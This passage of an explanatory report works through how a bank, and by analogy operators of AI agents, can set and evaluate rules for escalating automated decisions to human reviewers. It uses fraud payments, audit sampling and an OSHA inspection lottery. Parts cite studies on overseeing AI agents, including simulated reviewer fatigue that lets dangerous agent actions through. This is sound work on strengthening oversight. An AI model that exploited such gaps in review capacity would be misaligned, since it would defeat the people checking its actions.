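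Rules that escalate a case when either stakes or uncertainty is high are popular because they are easy to explain and don't require an accurate probability for the largest cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives one such rule, under which an AI agent escalates if its confidence is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone.

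The tiered rule prevents 780 euros of loss. It chooses payment A over payment B because both are in the lowest tier, where the rule ignores the difference between 50 and 900 euros. More tiers would reduce this problem, and enough of them would bring the rule close to the expected-loss rule. But the bank needs past cases in every tier to estimate how often the model is wrong there. Huang and Zhou describe a similar trade-off for AI agents, in which coarse categories block safe actions and very fine ones make the classification a burden to maintain.

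Ranking also requires several cases to compare, but a payment that must settle within seconds can't wait for others to arrive. For such payments, the bank can set a cut-off on expected loss, say 110 euros, and adjust it during the day as the queue grows or shrinks.

Adding the floor replaces payment B with payment F and reduces the losses prevented from 895 euros with ranking alone to 860 euros. This comparison assumes that the 0.01% estimate for payment F is right.

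### When multiplication misleads

If the error probability of the million-euro payment is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, its expected loss is 1,000 euros instead of 100, and it moves from fourth place to first. A bank checks its model on a validation set of past cases with known outcomes, but few such sets are large enough to distinguish rates this close. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, a set of 1,000 cases would have a 37% chance of containing no errors.

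To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of *n* error-free cases in a row is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about that number. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is three divided by the rate, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 error-free cases. If one error occurs, the requirement for 0.1% rises to about 4,750 cases.

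These have to be large payments, because a good record on 50-euro payments is weak evidence about million-euro ones. A bank that makes ten million-euro payments each working day collects about 2,500 cases a year. It would need more than a year to establish a rate of 0.1% and twelve years to establish 0.01%. By then it would have replaced the model, and fraudsters would have changed their methods.

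Multiplying the stakes by the probability of error also ignores how hard a loss would be to absorb. A 200-euro payment with a 50% chance of being wrong has the same expected loss as payment F, but any bank can absorb 200 euros, while a small bank might struggle to absorb a million.

### What a mandatory-review floor costs

The lack of evidence about very small probabilities is the best argument for a floor, and it also suggests where to put one. Suppose a review takes five minutes and the capacity price is 10 euros a minute, so a review costs 50 euros. If the bank can show only that the error rate is below 0.1%, any payment above 50,000 euros could have an expected loss of more than 50 euros, so it may be worth reviewing. With only 300 error-free cases, the bank could show only that the rate is below 1%, and the floor would be 5,000 euros. Both floors would be higher if reviewers sometimes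 blocked genuine payments.

Auditors set a floor for individual review based on the loss they can tolerate. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US audit regulator, tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample. Its example is a single item that could be misstated by as much as the auditor will accept for the whole account.

With a floor, most of the decisions people review are correct. If one in 50,000 payments of a million euros is wrong, as in the earlier example of dual control, five-minute reviews take about 4,200 hours for each error. Even if the reviewers catch every error, they save about 4 euros a minute, less than half of what their time is worth elsewhere. A bank with that record could reasonably raise the floor. But the bank built that record while every large payment needed approval, which may have deterred dishonest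 employees, so errors could become more common once the approvals stop.

A long queue can also make reviewers less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer made no errors in the first 25 reviews, then its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. At the best setting, it escalated 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

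Turan assumed this decline instead of measuring it in people, and the result follows from that assumption. The test set was also full of dangerous actions, unlike a queue of routine large payments. Still, a bank can guard against this kind of fatigue with little effort by putting the largest payments at the start of a shift and keeping the queue short.

### Checking the cases that no rule escalates

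Every rule leaves most cases to the model, and the bank can learn whether that was wise only by checking some of them. The obvious method is to draw a random sample in which each unescalated case is equally likely to be chosen. Because the sample does not depend on the bank's estimates of stakes and probability, it can reveal errors that those estimates would hide.

But a random sample includes few large payments. Auditors have long dealt with this by using monetary-unit sampling, in which they in effect draw individual euros and examine the payments that contain them, so a payment's chance of selection grows with its amount. AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), an Australian standard that follows the international one, explains that the method directs effort to larger items and can reduce the sample size. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023),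 which covers audits of EU regional and social spending, requires auditors who use the method to examine nearly every item larger than the sampling interval, which is the distance between one selected euro and the next.

Suppose ten unescalated payments total 50,000 euros and an auditor has time to check five. The starting interval is 50,000 divided by 5, or 10,000 euros. One payment, of 18,000 euros, is larger than that, so the auditor is certain to check it. The other nine total 32,000 euros, and with four checks left the new interval is 8,000 euros. The auditor lists the nine payments with a running total and picks a random starting point up to 8,000, in this case 3,000. The auditor then checks the payments that contain euros number 3,000, 11,000, 19,000 and 27,000.

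| Payment (euros) | Running total (euros) | Selected euro | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | – | 6% |
| 7,000 | 7,500 | 3,000th | 88% |
| 1,200 | 8,700 | – | 15% |
| 3,000 | 11,700 | 11,000th | 38% |
| 300 | 12,000 | – | 4% |
| 6,000 | 18,000 | – | 75% |
| 4,000 | 22,000 | 19,000th | 50% |
| 7,500 | 29,500 | 27,000th | 94% |
| 2,500 | 32,000 | – | 31% |

If the 4,000-euro payment is fraudulent, the auditor estimates a loss of 8,000 euros among the nine payments, because a payment of that size had a 50% chance of being selected and so represents two such payments. As the PCAOB standard requires, the auditor then adds any error found in the 18,000-euro payment, which represents only itself. An estimate based on one fraud is very rough, so a real sample would have to be much larger.

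Monetary-unit sampling works badly when the recorded amount understates the harm. In the earlier invented example, the bank reviews 500 of a day's 10,000 payments, selected by expected loss, and leaves 9,000 small payments and 500 large ones unreviewed. If a faulty update let through 100 fraudulent 50-euro payments each day, a daily random sample of 100 unreviewed payments would include about one of them. A monetary-unit sample of the same size would consist almost entirely of large payments and would include one of the frauds about every three weeks. The bank therefore has reason to divide its checks between the two methods.

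The bank can also sample more heavily from groups of cases where it expects the model to fail, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends for agent monitors. Those groups will then be overrepresented, so the bank must reweight the results to match the real mix of cases before estimating an overall error rate.

### Cheaper responses for the middle range

Many payments are too risky to ignore but not risky enough to justify an analyst's time. Suppose a 2,000-euro payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent. The expected loss is 20 euros, so a 50-euro review isn't worthwhile. But if asking the customer to confirm the payment costs 50 cents in time and annoyance and stops 40% of frauds, it saves an expected 8 euros. When the customer confirms, the chance of fraud falls to about 0.6%, and the bank can release the payment.

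| Response | Example | When it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold a transfer to a new recipient for two hours | Nobody learns anything new during the wait |
| Second model | Ask a model built on different data to check the decision | Both models make the same mistakes |
| Customer confirmation | Show the recipient and amount and ask again | A fraudster has persuaded the customer, or a thief has the phone |
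| Lower limit | Release 1,000 euros now and the rest tomorrow | The same fraud hits thousands of accounts |
| Reversible action | Freeze an account instead of closing it | The harm happens before anyone can lift the freeze |

AI agents can often make an action reversible by staging the work. For example, an agent could edit 200 customer records in a copy of the database, and a person could compare the copy with the original before the changes take effect.

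Another option is a shorter review. *Queue & AI* (2026) analyses how long a reviewer should check an AI system's draft when more checking catches more errors but delays other work. The reviewer should skip the check if the risk is below a threshold, and above that threshold checking time should grow with the logarithm of the risk. Suppose every two minutes of checking halves the remaining chance of an error and an analyst's time is worth 10 euros a minute. A review is worth starting when the expected loss exceeds about 29 euros, and each doubling of the expected loss justifies two more minutes. Payment C would get about five minutes and payment E about nine. The calculation assumes that enough checking would catch every error, which is too optimistic for a fraud that looks genuine in every record the bank holds.

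### A procedure for setting the rule

The bank should first define the harm it wants to prevent and whose losses count, because its staff may disagree. Turan had language models play three reviewers and label the same 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real staff may disagree more or less than this, but the bank can run the same test with its own analysts before it builds one person's judgement into a threshold.

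Next, the bank should estimate the error probability separately for each tier of stakes, using past decisions it has checked. Where a tier has few cases, the bank should use the highest error rate consistent with the evidence. For example, if it has checked 300 large payments and found no errors, it should assume an error rate of about 1% rather than zero.

The bank also has to measure how often its reviewers are right, ideally by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. *READY or Not* (2026) shows how much this figure can affect the number of an AI agent's cases that people must review for the whole system to reach a required reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to review.

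Each review by a weaker reviewer adds less reliability, so a bank that sets a reliability target could end up giving its worst reviewers the most work. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on every kind of case and the target is 76%. If the reviewers are right 90% of the time, the bank must send them 30% of cases. If they are right 80% of the time, it must send them 60%. A rule that minimises cost does the opposite, as in the river study by Yu and colleagues, where the system escalated less when the reviewer was less accurate.

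The fourth step is to set review capacity in minutes rather than cases, and to subtract the time the floor will take. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on reviewing AI-generated submissions, explains that capping reviewers' workload protects them from overload, but the backlog still grows if more work enters the queue than they can finish. If a bank sends 520 payments a day to review and its analysts can review 500, 400 payments will be waiting after 20 working days. The paper proposes adjusting the conditions for entering the queue, much as a road toll rises with traffic.

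*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, in each risk tier and period. Organisations should track how old the queue is, how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the system, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the AI agents down, pause low-priority ones, or add reviewers.

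This matters because the report also recommends human review for any action that is high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low in confidence. That is an either-signal rule with five triggers, so it could easily produce more cases than people can read. An organisation could then slow the agents and keep the rule intact, or keep their speed by raising the thresholds, which would leave more risky actions unreviewed. Reid and colleagues don't suggest a number for the maximum load, so each organisation has to find its own.

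The bank can then run each candidate rule on several months of past payments and count the reviews it would have required each day. A rule that averages 430 reviews a day may require 900 on the last working day of the month, when firms pay salaries.

Once the rule is in use, the bank can check whether its error estimates still hold by using the samples of unescalated payments. It should repeat the estimates whenever it changes the model, the reviewers' tools or the kinds of payment it handles, since a threshold that suited the old model may be wrong for the new one. It should also schedule a review, because fraudsters can change their methods even when nothing changes at the bank.

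## How should an escalation policy be evaluated?

Even with up-to-date error estimates, a bank may not know whether its escalation rule prevents more harm than another rule would with the same staff.

### Harm averted per reviewer hour

The most direct measure takes the harm that would have occurred without review, subtracts the harm that occurs with it, and divides by the reviewers' time:

harm averted per reviewer hour = (harm without review − harm with review) / hours of review.

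The harm with review includes any damage the reviewers cause, such as blocking genuine payments. On the invented day with 10,000 payments, 500 reviews take 50 hours if analysts do ten an hour. The table compares the three rankings, again assuming analysts make no mistakes.

| Ranked by | Errors caught | Loss prevented (euros) | Loss prevented per hour (euros) | Correct decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
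| Uncertainty | 100 | 5,000 | 100 | 97.5% |
| Amount | 4.9 | 97,500 | 1,950 | 96.6% |
| Expected loss | 7.25 | 145,000 | 2,900 | 96.6% |

Ranking by uncertainty gives the most accurate decisions but prevents the least harm, because a 50-euro error lowers accuracy as much as a 20,000-euro one. The other two rankings are almost equally accurate, although one prevents 47,500 euros more harm than the other.

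Average savings per hour can mislead when two rules use different numbers of hours. Under the expected-loss ranking, the first 50 reviews take five hours and save 20,000 euros an hour, while the other 450 save 1,000 euros an hour. Stopping after five hours would keep the average high but lose the bank another 45,000 euros a day. Rules should be compared at the same number of hours. To decide how many analysts to employ, the bank needs to know how much the last hour of review saves rather than the average.

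The bank could also hold the harm averted constant and compare reviewer hours. Ranking by amount takes 500 reviews to save 97,500 euros, and ranking by expected loss takes 49. An evaluator could accurately report the same change of rule as averting 49% more harm in the same hours or the same harm in 90% fewer hours. The rule that Gocmen and colleagues simulated also looked better when they measured reviewer hours saved than when they measured harmful views prevented.

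### Harm that leaves no record

Once someone reviews a case, nobody can observe what would have happened without the review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem, known as selective labels, in online fraud, where a shop can find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it accepts the purchase. Hospitals likewise can't observe whether a patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it.

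A bank should count a blocked payment as prevented fraud only if the payment was fraudulent. Suppose an analyst blocks 100 payments of 1,000 euros each, and 30 of them were fraudulent. The analyst saved 30,000 euros and inconvenienced 70 honest customers. If the bank counted every blocked payment as prevented fraud, it would report a saving of 100,000 euros, and the analyst could increase that figure just by blocking more payments.

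Leitão and colleagues describe an approach that counts only money the company can observe. An accepted purchase earns revenue if it is genuine and loses money if it is fraudulent, while a declined purchase always counts as zero. The company then doesn't have to guess which declined purchases were fraudulent. But this method doesn't count the harm to an honest customer whose purchase is declined, so it can't show whether the reviewers are too strict.

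### Creating a comparison group

The bank can measure the effect of review by randomly leaving some cases unreviewed. This costs least near the threshold, where a review is worth about as much as it costs. Suppose a review costs 50 euros at the capacity price, and the bank normally escalates payments with an expected loss above that. For payments with an expected loss between 40 and 60 euros, it instead chooses at random which to review. After three months, it has reviewed 2,000 of these payments and released another 2,000 without review.

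| | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to fraud | 20,000 euros | 90,000 euros |
| Harm from wrongful blocks | 10,000 euros | 0 |
| Total harm | 30,000 euros | 90,000 euros |

Review prevented 60,000 euros of harm, or 30 euros per payment, so the bank should raise its threshold. The bank still has to estimate the harm from wrongful blocks, which it could do by asking the customers. The experiment also provides little evidence about payments far above the threshold, where fraud may look different and analysts may be better or worse at recognising it.

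A holdout sample covers the whole range. The bank exempts a random 1% of escalated payments from review and lets the automated decision stand, so each exempted payment represents a hundred escalated ones. This also works for payments that the software blocks by itself. If the bank releases a random 1% of those and 40% turn out to be genuine, about 40% of all the blocks were wrong. But the bank would knowingly send some money to criminals, so it would have to limit the sample to small amounts and refund the victims.

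The bank may also be able to use differences between its analysts. Suppose it assigns 1,000 similar payments at random to each of two analysts.

| | Payments blocked | Frauds among the released payments |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient analyst | 100 | 30 |
| Strict analyst | 200 | 10 |

If a strict and a lenient analyst review similar sets of payments, and the strict one blocks 100 more payments and lets through 20 fewer frauds, then about 80 of the extra blocks stopped genuine payments. This estimate doesn't require releasing any payment that an analyst wanted to block. But it covers only the extra blocks, not the 100 payments that the lenient analyst would also have blocked. It also fails if the strict analyst gets the more suspicious cases.

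None of these methods justifies withholding review from the most serious cases. A hospital can't leave a patient with a NEWS2 score of 9 unseen to find out what happens, and a bank shouldn't release a suspicious million-euro payment to add to a sample. For such cases, an organisation can compare two kinds of review, such as one analyst against two, or introduce a new system in stages, as Kaiser Permanente did. Random selection is easiest to defend when there are too few reviewers to cover every case, because some cases will go without review however the organisation chooses them.

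### A lottery for workplace inspections

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studies a lottery that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, used to choose which workplaces to inspect. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces that had the highest injury rates two years earlier. Most of its local offices had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on their list, so each office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software drew that many workplaces at random.

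Johnson and colleagues compared 6,977 entries that the lottery selected from the 2001 to 2010 lists with 9,164 that it did not select. They estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries (those causing days away from work) by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a Conversable Economist blog post that quotes the paper, puts the social benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times OSHA's cost.

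Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, gives a more cautious account of the same lottery in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, relying on the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance. Being selected lowered serious injuries by 3% over four years, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Only about 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected in that time, so the reduction per inspected workplace was 4%, or 0.8 injuries.

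The gap between 0.8 and 2.4 injuries probably arises largely because OSHA later inspected many of the workplaces that were not selected in the lottery. Arnold Ventures did not adjust for this and calls its figure conservative. The published estimate also covers an extra year. An inspection seems worthwhile on either figure, since Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of one serious injury at about $53,500 and an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. But estimates of the harm averted can differ by a factor of three even when workplaces are chosen by lottery.

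Inspections can also change which injuries a workplace reports. An inspection may lead managers to keep better records, which makes safety appear to get worse, or it may frighten them into hiding injuries. When Johnson and colleagues excluded workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping, the estimated effect of being selected rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.0%. A bank has a similar problem if analysts who phone customers discover frauds that nobody would otherwise have reported, so it has to look equally hard for fraud among the payments it didn't review.

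### High risk or high benefit?

Review can prevent more harm in a lower-risk case than in a higher-risk one. Suppose two payments of 20,000 euros have a 10% and a 5% chance of being fraudulent. The first looks like a scam that the customer will insist on paying, and analysts stop only 20% of those. The second looks like an account takeover, and they stop 80% of those. Reviewing the first payment prevents an expected loss of 400 euros, compared with 800 for the second. Epic's sepsis model had a similar weakness, because many of the patients it correctly identified were already receiving treatment.

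Johnson and colleagues used the OSHA lottery to compare the two ways of choosing. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. A second predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent, by comparing workplaces the lottery had selected with similar ones it hadn't. The researchers split the lottery data in half 250 different ways, each time fitting both models on one half and testing them on the other. The table compares the injuries averted under each rule, as quoted by Conversable Economist, with what OSHA's own programme achieved with the same number of inspections.

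| Inspect the workplaces with the most | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| Injuries in the past four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
| Predicted reduction in injuries | 2.2 times as many |

Choosing workplaces by predicted benefit therefore achieved only about 5% more than choosing them by predicted risk. It showed no advantage in a separate check on the lists from 2007 to 2010. Selection for inspection prevented 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the highest predicted benefit. The margins of error are too wide to say which rule was better.

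The two rankings would be identical if every inspection prevented the same percentage of injuries, because the workplaces with the most injuries would then also gain the most. Benefit is also harder to predict. The risk model explained about 70% of the variation in injuries among workplaces not selected by the lottery. Nobody can test the benefit model in the same way, since no workplace can be both inspected and not inspected over the same period.

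*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) similarly found that choosing people for social programmes by risk tended to do better than choosing them at random, but that the available data were often too thin to predict who would benefit most. In simulations with more accurate predictions of benefit, choosing by benefit did better than choosing by risk, even if policymakers gave some priority to people at high risk. A bank with few past reviews of large payments should therefore probably rank payments by expected loss first, and adjust for the benefit of review only where it has good evidence, for example that its analysts rarely stop a certain kind of scam.

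Most of the improvement over OSHA's own programme came from simpler changes. OSHA used a single year's injury rate, and Conversable Economist points out that these rates fluctuate, so one bad year could put a fairly safe workplace on the list. OSHA also ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the risk model predicted the number of injuries. A workshop with 50 workers and 12 injuries per 100 workers has 6 injuries a year, while a factory with 1,000 workers and 5 injuries per 100 workers has 50. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries, it prevents about half an injury a year at the workshop and 4.5 at the factory.

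The comparison held the number of inspections constant but not the inspectors' hours. Larger workplaces presumably take longer to inspect, so the gain per hour is probably smaller than the table suggests. In the study of tax audits, the advantage of ranking by expected amount disappeared once the budget was held constant.

A new rule can also change how people behave before anyone reviews them. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on an OSHA inspection list. Those just above were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years. Among workplaces that weren't inspected, the two groups had about as many injuries as each other the following year, so the threat of inspection alone seems to have changed little. But OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and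 the cut-off changed most years. Fraudsters, by contrast, can test a bank's limits every day, so a rule that does well on last year's payments may do worse once they discover it.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers often evaluate alerts by their net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alerts from the number of true ones:

net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Here *n* is the number of patients, *TP* the number of true alerts and *FP* the number of false ones. The threshold *t* is the lowest risk at which the hospital considers an alert worth answering. A threshold of 5% means the hospital would accept 19 false alerts for each true one, so each false alert counts as 1/19 of a true one.

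The invented ward score from earlier raised 7 true and 99 false alerts among 1,000 patients. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is 0.007 − 0.099/19, or about 0.0018, which is equivalent to 1.8 true alerts per 1,000 patients with no false ones. If the hospital's staff were busier and its threshold were 10%, the net benefit would be −0.004, and the hospital would do better without the alerts. Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so hospitals with different workloads can each find the result that applies to them.

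Net benefit is easier to calculate than harm averted per hour, because it needs only the patients' outcomes and a threshold. But it gives every true alert the same value, whether or not the doctor could still help. It also ignores differences in stakes between cases. On the invented day at the bank, the uncertainty ranking finds 100 errors in 500 reviews and the expected-loss ranking finds about 7, so the uncertainty ranking has the higher net benefit at every threshold.

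A bank can correct this by giving each level of stakes its own threshold. If a review costs 5 euros and reviewers make no mistakes, the threshold is 5/*L*, where *L* is the loss from an error. Multiplying the net benefit by *L* − 5 gives the savings per payment after review costs. For the whole day, the total is 2,500 euros for the uncertainty rule and 142,500 for the expected-loss rule. These are the savings in the earlier table minus the 2,500 euros that 500 reviews cost, so the corrected measure ranks the rules in the same order as harm averted per hour.

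### Why the results are noisy

When a few cases cause most of the harm, luck strongly affects any measurement of that harm. The expected-loss ranking prevents an average of 145,000 euros of loss a day, but that figure comes from only about seven errors, and the saving on a given day would typically be about 50,000 euros above or below the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a second rule prevents 10% more loss, the bank would need to try each rule for about 200 days.

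Even 400 days could be too short. If analysts stop a single fraud of 2 million euros in that time, the daily average for whichever rule is in use rises by 10,000 euros, which is two thirds of the difference the bank is trying to detect.

Meta's trial included about 2.15 million reviews, but the 95% interval for its gain still ran from 0.9% to 25.2%. The interval is probably wide partly because views are concentrated in a few posts. A trial can also contain less information than its number of reviews suggests, because a wave of abuse may affect thousands of posts in one language at once. Even with more reviews, the trial wouldn't have directly counted the harm from posts that nobody reviewed, because Avadhanula and colleagues defined the total as the integrity value of the posts sent to reviewers.

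A bank can reduce the noise by having both rules rank the same payments each day. It then needs to examine only the payments on which the rules disagree, because the others don't help show which rule is better. If it randomises review among the disputed payments, it should randomise small and large ones separately so that most of the large ones don't end up in either the reviewed or the unreviewed group by chance.

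Another way is to replace each actual loss with the error probability multiplied by the stakes. Gocmen and colleagues did this for views of violating posts, because the true figure can't be observed for posts that nobody reviews. This reduces the effect of chance in whether a particular post broke the rules, but the result then depends on the model's own probabilities, so a confident high-stakes error would add little to the estimated loss. The bank can also cap each loss at, say, 100,000 euros, but a rule would then get little credit for stopping the largest frauds.

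Before any trial, the bank can measure how much harm averted varies by chance. Johnson and colleagues ran 500 simulated lotteries that assigned imaginary inspections at random, then chose the method of analysis that most reliably found no effect. A bank could repeatedly split past days under the same rule into two random groups and calculate the difference in harm averted between them. If the difference often exceeds 10%, a 10% gain in the real trial is weak evidence.

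### What to report beside the average

An average can hide the results that matter most to some customers. The table shows an invented report on two rules after three months.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted per reviewer hour | 2,900 euros | 2,700 euros |
| Largest loss on a payment nobody reviewed | 1.8 million euros | 90,000 euros |
| Average fraud loss per low-income customer | 3.10 euros | 2.20 euros |
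| Time on hold, slowest 5% of escalated payments | Over 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| Genuine payments wrongly blocked | 410 | 260 |

Rule A has the better average, but a bank could reasonably choose rule B. The hourly figure may already include the harm from delays and wrongful blocks. The bank should still report the delays and wrongful blocks separately, because readers who would weigh that harm differently need the original numbers.

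The largest missed loss is a single event, so it can't show which rule is better, but it can help the bank find out what went wrong. If rule A released the 1.8-million-euro payment because the model gave it a 0.001% chance of fraud, the bank has learned that such estimates are unreliable and that it may need to require review of all payments above a set amount.

Some evaluations from 2025 and 2026 report some of the items on this list. The Pix simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues reports expired alerts and wrongful blocks as well as victims' losses. The study of hateful tweets by Tonneau and colleagues reports results by language. Gocmen and colleagues include delay in their measure of harm by counting the views a post collects while it waits.

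With five measures, a bank can usually find one that favours the rule it already prefers, so it should choose its main measure and write down its method before it sees the results. Johnson and colleagues posted their plan publicly in 2015 and published an updated version in 2016 after finding minor mistakes, so outsiders could see what had changed.
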